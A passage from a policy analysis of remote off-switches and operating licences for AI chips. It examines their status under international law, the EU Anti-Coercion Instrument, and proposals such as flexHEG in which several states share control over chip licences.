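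The case for a stricter rule has grown stronger since 1986. Nicaragua could still trade with other countries, whereas a state that controls a hub can shut its target out of a whole industry. But many governments, including European ones, impose sanctions to change other countries' policies, so it is hard to show that they regard economic pressure as generally illegal. Ordinary trade negotiations also involve threats to withhold something.

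The Nicaragua judgment remains the safer guide to refusals to sell. Few lawyers would call it unlawful intervention if the United States stopped selling AI chips to a country because that country's companies were passing them to a foreign army. If the United States stopped sales until the country repealed a tax on American internet companies, the country would have a better argument that this was unlawful intervention, but would probably still lose.

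### Disabling equipment on foreign soil

A state that refuses to sell AI hardware acts within its own territory, but a command that shuts down a foreign data centre takes effect in another country. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, stated in the Lotus case of 1927 that a state normally may not exercise its power in another state's territory. Governments agree that this rule prohibits police from making arrests abroad without the host state's permission, but they disagree about whether it also covers signals sent to a computer.

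Many states have published positions on cyber operations. None of the positions below deals with operating licences, so the last column shows how each would probably apply to them.

| Position | On sovereignty | A data centre stopped by remote command |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 | No separate rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention | Unlawful if it amounts to coercion |
| United States, 2020 | No general ban on cyber operations in another country without its consent | Depends on the effects |
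| Germany, 2021 | Breached by physical harm or loss of function, unless minor | Probably unlawful |
| France, 2019 | Breached by effects on French territory caused by digital means | Unlawful |
| African Union, 2024 | Breached by any unauthorised access, with no minimum harm | Unlawful |

The United States, which would be most likely to hold this power, takes one of the more permissive positions. But even under the British view, a serious cut-off could be unlawful. In 2022 the British attorney general, Suella Braverman, said that disabling hospital computers could be unlawful intervention. A state that remotely stopped a foreign hospital's chips to force that country's government to change a policy would combine coercion with direct effects on foreign territory. The Nicaragua judgment would be a weak defence, because the economic measures in that case did not interfere with equipment in this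 way.

An expiring licence is legally more ambiguous than a stop command, because the controlling state sends nothing to disable the chip. It could argue that it has only declined to provide another file, as it might decline to provide another chip. A dependent state would reply that the file serves only to control equipment on its territory, and that a state which builds a lock into someone else's property is responsible for its effects. This reply is persuasive when the chip would otherwise have worked for years, but it is untested. A government choosing between the two designs would therefore have legal as well as technical reasons to prefer an expiring licence.

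A company's action counts as a state's only in certain circumstances, for example when the company acts on the state's instructions. If BIS ordered Nvidia to refuse renewals, the United States would be responsible. If Nvidia refused them over unpaid bills, contract law would normally govern the dispute. The case of Deye's inverters shows how hard it can be for owners to tell which has happened.

### Use of force and countermeasures

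The UN Charter bans the use of force and lets a state defend itself if it suffers an armed attack. Economic pressure alone does not count as force. Brazil proposed adding it to the ban in 1945, but the conference that drafted the Charter rejected the idea. Most governments judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its effects. Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that an operation that caused deaths, injuries or significant destruction would probably be a use of force.

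Disabling chips used to train models would fall well short of Koh's test if the chips worked again after a renewal, but disabling chips that run an air-traffic system might meet it if that caused a crash. The Netherlands went further in 2019, saying it could not rule out treating an operation with very serious financial or economic effects as a use of force. That might cover a shutdown of every data centre in a country, but few governments share this view.

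A state that has suffered an unlawful act can respond with countermeasures, which are peaceful steps that would otherwise be unlawful. It normally has to give notice of its response and demand that the other state stop. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end when the violation does. It may not violate fundamental human rights.

A controlling state could try to use these rules to justify a shutdown. If a government broke a treaty by passing AI chips to a third country, the controlling state might suspend licences for a similar number of chips and restore them once the government complied. Operating licences meet the reversibility requirement unusually well. The state would struggle to justify cutting off hospitals, or cutting off a whole country over a few hundred missing chips.

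A state that suffers an unlawful shutdown can also take countermeasures. It could suspend the patents and copyrights of American companies and let its own engineers try to remove the lock, but the engineers would still lack the signing key. A dependent state would probably have to retaliate in another part of the economy.

### What a buyer can consent to

Consent makes many intrusions lawful. A state can invite foreign troops or inspectors, and could presumably let a foreign authority switch off its chips. But consent covers only what the state agreed to. If a government accepted operating licences to prevent smuggling, the controlling state could not rely on that consent to justify switching off the chips in a tariff dispute.

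The buyer of AI chips is usually a company. By signing a purchase contract, a data-centre owner can accept Nvidia's terms and give up its own claim for damages, but it cannot waive the sovereignty of the country where the data centre stands. The contract would still help the controlling state, because access that the owner had authorised would be hard to call unauthorised. A government that knowingly let the chips in for years might also seem to have accepted the arrangement. To avoid this, a dependent state could approve imports on the written condition that nobody may disable the chips without its agreement.

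None of this helps a seller that hides the function, since a buyer cannot consent to something it does not know about. Bitmain's customers, for example, never agreed to the server check in their mining machines. A state that secretly had such a function built into exported chips would have a much weaker defence than one that published its licensing rules.

### The United Nations norm on hidden functions

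In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should use information technology. One is that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the products they buy, and should try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". Another is that a state should not knowingly support activity that violates its legal obligations and deliberately damages or impairs critical infrastructure.

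The General Assembly called on all countries to follow the norms. In 2021, a second group of experts explained them in more detail and suggested that governments prohibit companies from introducing harmful hidden functions. The norms are voluntary, and no court or inspectorate enforces them. A state that ignores one breaks international law only if its conduct also violates a binding rule.

The wording also leaves a large gap because it covers only functions that are both harmful and hidden. An off-switch that American law openly required would harm a buyer whose chips were shut off, but it would not be hidden. Governments might disagree about whether secret location tracking is harmful. The allegation behind China's H20 inquiry, that the chips can be secretly shut down, describes a function that would be both harmful and hidden, but no one has proved it.

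Dependent states can still cite the norm when they ask a supplier to disclose every remote function of a chip, and can point out that the supplier's own government accepted it. Disclosure would also make clear what the buyer had consented to.

### The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument

To avoid relying on international courts alone, the European Union adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It lets the Union retaliate when another country uses trade or investment to force a decision on the Union or a member state. According to GMF's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*, discussion of such a law began after the first Trump administration imposed steel tariffs, and China's pressure on Lithuania in 2021 was the law's immediate cause.

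The law applies when a country imposes or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. It covers omissions as well as actions, so refusing to renew chip licences could qualify. Officials must also consider how severe the measure is, whether the country has done this before, whether it has a legitimate and internationally recognised concern, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

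The June 2026 order against Anthropic probably would not have met this test, since the United States demanded nothing from Europe. The European Commission only warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The MATCH Act comes much closer to meeting the test, because it would press the Netherlands to tighten its own export controls. The United States would answer that keeping chipmaking equipment from a rival's army is a legitimate concern. A bill Congress has not passed also may not yet be a credible threat.

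The regulation sets out a gradual procedure:

| Stage | Who decides | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | 4 months |
| Declare that it is coercion | Member states, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Negotiate and assess whether to retaliate | Commission | 6 months |
| Wait before retaliation takes effect | Date set by the Commission | 3 months |

If every stage took its full time, retaliation would begin about 15 months after the examination opened. The Union can move faster and, in some cases, skip the final warning. But if the coercion were a refusal to renew 30-day licences, all the chips would probably stop working before the Commission finished its examination. The instrument is therefore more useful against a threat than against a sudden shutdown.

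The Union can respond by raising tariffs, restricting imports and exports, excluding foreign companies from public contracts, and limiting their services, investments, patents and access to finance. Its list of responses explicitly includes restrictions on exports of goods already under export control, which would cover ASML's machines. Restrictions on American cloud services would hurt American companies more directly, but they would also hurt European customers. A committee of national representatives votes on the Commission's choice, and if it reaches no opinion, the Commission has to amend its proposal or appeal to a higher committee.

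The Union had not used the instrument by early December 2026. In January, Sidley's *The EU's "Trade Bazooka"* (2026) described it as never used. That month, President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. European officials discussed using the instrument then, and Trump withdrew the threat. This may be a sign that the instrument deters, although Trump could easily have had other reasons.

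GTPO's policy paper *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (November 2026) argues that the vote at the second stage is the problem. It counts 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against member states since 2016, none of them involving 12 of the members. The most widespread case directly affected seven countries, but a qualified majority needs at least 15. A country under pressure therefore has to persuade many governments that have not been hurt and may fear retaliation. GTPO proposes letting the Commission declare that coercion exists, while member states keep control over the response. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) similarly argues that the Union already has the right tool against coercion but lacks the political will to use it.

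A cut-off of AI chips might overcome this problem if it affected the whole Union at once. But a controlling state could use operating licences against only one or two countries, which would give the others a reason to stay out of the dispute.

On 9 December 2026 the Commission proposed further trade defences. ABC News' *EU rolls out economic defenses aimed at China in all but name* (2026) reports that the Commission would gain broader powers to act without prior approval from national leaders and the European Parliament, and that member states could ask for financial help if they proved they had suffered coercion. The Commission also wants no single outside country to supply more than 65 percent of any strategic raw material. That ceiling does not cover AI chips. If it did, and Europe met it, losing American suppliers would make chips about 1.7 times as expensive in the earlier calculation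 with an elasticity of 3, compared with 5.8 times at a share of 97 percent.

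## Proposals for chips controlled by several states

Courts and trade retaliation work too slowly to help a country whose chips would stop within a month, so some researchers have looked for ways to build protection into the chip. If a chip accepted an operating licence only when several governments had signed it, no single government could decide whether it ran. States would keep the power over chips and share it, whereas the United States gave up its power to degrade GPS. The arrangement would be somewhat like the nuclear fuel bank, which keeps a reserve outside any one supplier's control.

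### A rule set and who may change it

The most detailed proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (flexHEG), the sealed design by Petrie and colleagues, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. A second chip, the guarantee processor, monitors the AI chip and enforces rules. It can also sign statements about the AI chip's work without revealing the details. For example, it can confirm that the AI chip trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation.

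If someone opens the enclosure, a detection circuit erases the secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The political effect of such a chip depends on who may change its rules. If only the owner can, nobody else gains power over it. The owner could still bind itself to a rule for a fixed period, and two rival governments could exchange such commitments and renew them before they expired. If one foreign state sets the rules, the owner depends on that state much as it would under an ordinary operating licence. The design also allows for a quorum, in which a set number of states must approve any change.

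David Dalrymple, one of the four designers, originally imagined a chip that would enforce agreed rules by itself, never report to any authority and refuse any update that weakened these protections. The team concluded that early versions could not do this, partly because engineers would have to define terms such as "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one. They also accepted that a binding international rule set "could be perceived as violating states' sovereignty". Sharing the power reduces the danger from any one government, but an outvoted country still loses control of its own data centres.

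### How many refusals stop the chips

Suppose *n* states each hold a signing key, and every chip needs a monthly licence signed by at least *k* of them. The chips stop if *n* − *k* + 1 states refuse to sign, because fewer than *k* remain.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips | States that can keep the chips running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Any 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | Any 2 |
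| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | Any 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | All 5 |

If all five states had to sign each licence, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. A state that depends on these licences is safest when few signatures are enough. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if a licence from any one of several major states is sufficient, those states can disable anyone's chips only if they all agree.

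The same choice makes smuggling harder to stop. The two numbers in each row add up to six, so if stopping an honest owner's chips takes one more refusal, keeping a smuggler's chips running takes one fewer signature. If 2 of 5 signatures are enough, any two governments could license smuggled chips indefinitely, and so could a thief with two stolen keys.

A low threshold also makes accidental failures less likely. If each of five states independently has a 1 percent chance of missing each monthly deadline, the chance that at least one renewal fails during the year is 45 percent under a 5-of-5 rule (1 − 0.99^60) and about 1 in 8,500 under a 3-of-5 rule.

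Now suppose the chips run by default and stop only if three of the five states sign an order. Any three states can block the order by not signing. If all five take a position, the result is the same as with a 3-of-5 licence, since under both systems the chips stop only if three states want them stopped. The systems can differ when a government does nothing. Suppose two states want to cut off a country's chips, two want to keep them running, and the fifth is undecided and signs nothing. Neither a licence nor a stop order would get three signatures, so the chips would stop under the licence system and keep running under the stop-order system.

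Delay therefore helps the states that want a cut-off if chips stop by default, and helps the owner if chips run by default. Governments are often slow to agree in a crisis, so the default could matter more than the number of signatures required. Dependent states would prefer chips that run by default, but an owner can block a stop order, which would make the system useless against smugglers. A licence that needs only one or two signatures may be the best compromise, because a few states could not easily withhold it.

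Control also depends on who holds the keys. If the United States and two close allies held three of the five, they could stop a country's chips under a 3-of-5 rule, but under a 2-of-5 rule the other two key holders could keep the chips running. Most countries would hold no key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, although a country in a dispute with its neighbours might be outvoted within its group.

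### Votes on the rules themselves

The voting mechanism is simple to program. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the engineering part of the proposal, describes a guarantee processor that computes a digital fingerprint of an update, counts the valid signatures from different authorised states, and accepts the update once it has enough. An update can also change the list of authorised states or the number of signatures required. If three of five states could approve any update, those three could remove the other two. The design allows a higher threshold for some kinds of change, and a dependent state would need one for changes to the voting system.

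Aarne and Petrie recommend requiring every approving state to sign any new rule set, which would give each of them a veto. Each rule set would expire, but if the states could not agree on the next one, a majority could extend the current rules.

If no extension were possible, one state could refuse to sign until the others met its demands. This threat would be most dangerous from a state that had secretly learned to bypass the lock on its own chips, since its chips would keep running when everyone else's stopped. Requiring a majority for an extension does not remove the problem, because if there are only three approvers, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

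Aarne and Petrie warn that states with enough votes could write a general rule that slows a type of chip or AI model used mainly in one country. Such a rule would look neutral but work as a sanction against that country.

### What engineers have built

In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured a flexHEG, tested one against physical attack, or built a prototype of a system in which several parties jointly approve training runs. Some of the components already exist. Nvidia's chips can prove their identity, and open-source security processors such as OpenTitan could be the basis for a guarantee processor. Researchers have also used existing hardware to let an outside evaluator test an AI model without seeing its weights or revealing the test.

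The remaining work looks affordable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. At the price Chinese companies agreed to pay, $100 million would buy only about 3,700 H200s. The plan allows 2 to 10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure and 10 to 40 for designing the processor. If the parts fit easily into modern data centres, the mechanism could be deployed within two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for chip designers to build it into new products.

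These estimates come from people who want the project funded, and they cover a first version. Protecting the chips from a determined state that possesses them is much harder. O'Gara and colleagues, who include academic specialists in hardware security, list this as an open research problem.

### The tools that treaties need

Ansari's study is the broadest assessment of whether hardware could support agreements of this kind. It rates 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor the use of chips, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Ansari also judges which mechanisms suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, multilateral treaties and voluntary schemes by companies. Some of the results most relevant to shared control are:

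| Mechanism | Readiness | Where it fits well |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Currently deployable | Agreements between two states |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | Treaties |
| Software checks on a chip's location | Near-term | Agreements between two states |
| Meters that count a chip's computation | Requires R&D | Treaties |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D | Treaties |
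| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | Treaties |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. Physical inspection is an important exception, since nuclear safeguards have long been based on it. But inspectors can visit a site only occasionally, and they cannot see what a chip computed before they arrived.

Development and deployment could take six to eight years or more. Such features can be imposed on the whole industry because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken between about 2032 and 2036. Work that began in 2026 might finish just in time or too late. These dates are rough, since one author assigned the ratings from published literature and the estimate of when concentration will weaken is a judgement about how fast China and others will advance.

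Ansari argues that better engineering cannot resolve the sovereignty objection, because a few chip-producing states would still control infrastructure on which everyone else relies. He predicts that other countries will reject any design that gives one state this authority, whatever its technical merit. This prediction is probably too strong. American allies bought the F-35 knowing that it depended on American support, and a country with no comparable supplier of AI chips might accept a lock to get them. The prediction is more likely to hold for countries that have an alternative.

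### Chips that stop in the wrong place

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang compare AI chips to materials for weapons of mass destruction. They want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Under their proposal, a chip could "automatically deactivate or limit its functionality" if timing checks against landmarks showed that it had moved to an unauthorised area. They argue that even bitter adversaries should want this, because a catastrophe would benefit none of them.

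Kellerman replies that the scheme would be "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". The US government could demand location data from American chip companies and could plausibly order them to disable the chips in a war. He calls the three men's hope for cooperation admirable but thinks coercion is more likely.

Both sides describe the same mechanism accurately. A lock that disables a stolen chip in a terrorist's hands can also disable a chip in a hospital if somebody changes the list of authorised places. Hendrycks and his co-authors are more convincing about the danger of smuggling, but Kellerman is more convincing about what governments do with such tools. The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports Kellerman, because officials who were worried about a security flaw used export controls to cut off every foreign user.

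The dispute would be less severe if several states controlled the landmarks. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could trust landmarks run by different governments, so that no single government could disable it by refusing to reply. They also suggest letting chips contact landmarks anonymously, which would make it difficult to single out one owner. But a landmark in Chile is too far away to confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, so Malaysia would be protected only if several independent governments ran landmarks close to it.

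### Hidden functions and inspection

Shared control of the official lock would do little good if the maker had also built a secret one. A guarantee processor could keep an outside command from reaching the AI chip, but it could not necessarily stop a timer hidden inside that chip, one of the methods that the Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian described. The firmware could also contain malicious code.

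Aarne and Petrie discuss three ways to establish trust. Experts from several countries could review an existing design, work together on a new one, or have each rival bloc supply its own guarantee processor. In the last arrangement, every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if they disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly let its own chips break the rules. In one example they give, the extra hardware raises the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent.

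However, requiring two processors to agree works like a 2-of-2 vote, so either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give a different answer. Redundancy protects rivals against cheating, but it could leave a dependent state vulnerable to a shutdown by either of two governments.

Someone would also have to inspect the finished devices. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed testing of one in every thousand, including images of the circuits to compare with the published design. The chance of catching at least one bad device in a batch of *m* is:

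1 − 0.999^*m*

Sampling has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one device if 1,000 are compromised, and a more than 99 percent chance if 5,000 are. It therefore works fairly well against a large secret diversion, but it would probably miss 100 altered devices, with only about a 10 percent chance of catching one.

If the maker put an off-switch in every chip sold to a dependent state, the first chip inspected would contain it, but the inspectors might not recognise it. A small guarantee processor with a published design is much easier to check than the AI chip beside it. Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing devices to customers at random, which is particularly useful for small buyers. A maker that wanted to sabotage Malaysia's chips during production would have to sabotage everyone's, including those of customers with better laboratories. Random distribution would not protect Malaysia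 against a later firmware update aimed only at its chips.

Few countries could afford to verify chips alone. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur. These authorities would verify chips and handle disputes, so that wealthy states would not do all the checking. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks smaller countries could also pool their experts and equipment. This would give them a better chance of finding a fault, but the chipmaker would still have to hand over designs it normally keeps secret.

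### Why the controlling state might refuse

Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than engineering. He argues that leading states would accept a shared standard out of self-interest, because otherwise manufacturers would face differing national rules, which they dislike. This explains why Nvidia might want one standard, but it is a weak reason for the United States to let other governments vote on its use of power, since American rules already apply to most of the industry.

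The effect of the lock would depend heavily on whether it covered chips inside the United States. If it covered only exported chips, a shutdown would do Americans little harm, and they would have little reason to restrain their government. If it covered all chips, the United States would be exposing far more computing power than any other country, because by the figures Gomes cites it has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent.

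Aarne and Petrie offer a stronger motive, which is fear of an uncontrolled race between two great powers. They give continued cooperation a value of 1 and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. If *W* is the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins, neither state gains by breaking it as long as:

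W × (1 − d) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state should stay unless its chance of winning is above 74 percent. If winning is worth twice as much, that threshold falls to 56 percent. The result depends heavily on how much the two governments value winning over cooperation, which nobody can measure.

This model leaves out dependent states. In it, the United States and China have a reason to limit each other, but neither has a reason to give Malaysia or Brazil a vote. The two powers might well agree on a lock that protected each of them from the other and left all other states subject to both.

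A chip-making state could also leave such an arrangement more easily than its customers. Aarne and Petrie note that it could resume making chips without the mechanism, though this would take time and warn the other states. A country without a chip industry would not have that option.

### Rivals outside the agreement

For now, chips made openly without the lock are a greater danger than chips made in secret. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), covert factories cannot make the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC dominates the packaging process that joins these processors to their memory. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from a small number of plants. But Huawei makes its chips openly, and China could refuse to put a foreign lock in them. Kellerman thinks Chinese alternatives would eliminate any power the United States gained from remote disablement. They would also weaken a quorum,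 because its votes would affect only owners of chips that contained the lock.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would withhold the most advanced chips from non-members. This would give non-members a powerful incentive to join while members controlled nearly all the supply. It would also make joining much less voluntary, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions do for buyers of nuclear fuel.

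### What each party would gain

The United States would gain customers with less reason to buy from Huawei or build their own chips. A promise that Washington cannot break alone is more believable than the "ironclad" promise made to the United Arab Emirates. Reliable checks might also let the United States relax some export controls, though O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments might require extremely high confidence first.

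China could gain a veto over rules for the most powerful AI systems. In one version Aarne and Petrie discuss, each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power, and the state that was behind could use this threat to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. China would probably want this more than the United States, at least while American chips were better. In return, it would have to install the same disabling mechanism in its own data centres.

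Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could ask for keys in exchange for their cooperation, since nobody can make the most advanced chips without their companies. They would have a formal share in decisions that the United States now often makes for them. They would also face pressure from the United States and China before every important vote.

Dependent states would gain least from shared control if their chips would otherwise have no remote lock, because a lock controlled by five governments is more dangerous to them than no lock. Shared control becomes attractive if the alternative is a lock that the United States controls alone, or no access to advanced chips. A careful buyer would then ask for long licences, renewal that needs the approval of only a few governments, a vote of its own, and a guaranteed minimum of computing power.

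States could also decide jointly which chip sales to refuse, without controlling chips already installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a common list of restricted countries, with an international authority in effect granting the export licences. This would need no new hardware. The United States would give up its freedom to restrict buyers on its own but would keep a vote. A buyer that lost the vote could still use the chips it already had.
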